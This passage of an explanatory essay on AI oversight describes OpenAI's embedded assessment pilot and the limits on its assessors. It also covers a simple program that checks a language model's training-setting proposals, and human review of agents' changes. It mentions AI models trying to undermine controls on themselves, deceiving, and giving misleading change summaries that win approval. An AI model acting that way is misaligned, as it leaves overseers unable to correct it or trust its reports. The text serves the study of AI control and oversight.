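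In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

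According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by contrast, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, so Transluce is monitoring OpenAI's monitors.

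Apollo Research also negotiated what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. METR's right to disclose redactions serves a similar purpose. Without such rights, readers could mistake a restricted investigation for a complete one, just as GitLab's staff mistook the absence of warnings for working backups. Apollo has already used its right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

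OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

The assessors need checking as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away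 any authority METR has over it.

Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has openly reported how much evidence Anthropic removed. But the objection about authority is sound, because METR can observe and publish but can't order Anthropic to change anything. Because METR works with both companies, a weakness in its methods could affect both assessments.

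### A small check at the end of the chain

A designer could instead end the chain with a check that is simple enough for people to verify completely and that the system can't alter. *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026) describes such a design. A language model, GPT-5.4, monitors another model's training and proposes changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each round of training alters the model. A small conventional program checks each proposal and rejects any change to a setting that isn't on a fixed list, any value outside a fixed range, and any change that is too large for one step. The language model can't alter the training code or the goal of the training.

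There is a strong case for using a short program as the check. People can read it line by line and test it on every type of proposal. It doesn't have the misconceptions that language models share, and a persuasive explanation can't change its result. It is more like Carter and Schneider's parity checker than an AI judge, because its designers can list exactly what it is supposed to catch.

The program's simplicity also limits what it can catch. Suppose the learning rate has to stay between 0.0001 and 0.001 and can at most halve or double in one step. The program would reject a proposal to set it to 0.5 but accept a cut from 0.0008 to 0.0004, even if training needed a higher rate. Rao and Advani state that their program doesn't check whether the language model's assessment is correct, and that its limits don't formally guarantee safety. In one experiment, the language model's supervision reduced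 the final error measure by 54.3% compared with the same faulty training plan left alone. This shows that the supervision was useful, but not how much the simple check contributed.

Decisions that no simple rule can judge would then go to people. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that mechanical checks handle agents' many routine changes, while people have the final say on anything that alters a recorded decision or a contract between parts of the system. Such cases are rare, so people could give each one proper attention.

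The objection to relying on human reviewers is that people make mistakes too and can't follow everything. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day and 50 of them need a human decision. A few reviewers could handle 50, but something has to pick them out. If a model picks them out and misses one in ten, five changes a day that needed a human decision take effect without one. The reviewers would probably also rely on a model's summary of each change, so a misleading summary could get a bad change approved. Diffusion of responsibility can also affect groups of people, just as it affects teams of agents.

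People may still add something that another model would not, because people's mistakes are less alike than models' mistakes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is rough because Kohli sampled from pooled answers instead of testing actual panels. It may also favour people, since the human majority defined the right answers.

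A human reviewer can also prevent harm without finding the fault, by refusing a change that the agent can't explain clearly enough for the reviewer to follow. This works only if the change can't go ahead without approval, and a reviewer who refused every unclear change would block a lot of good work.
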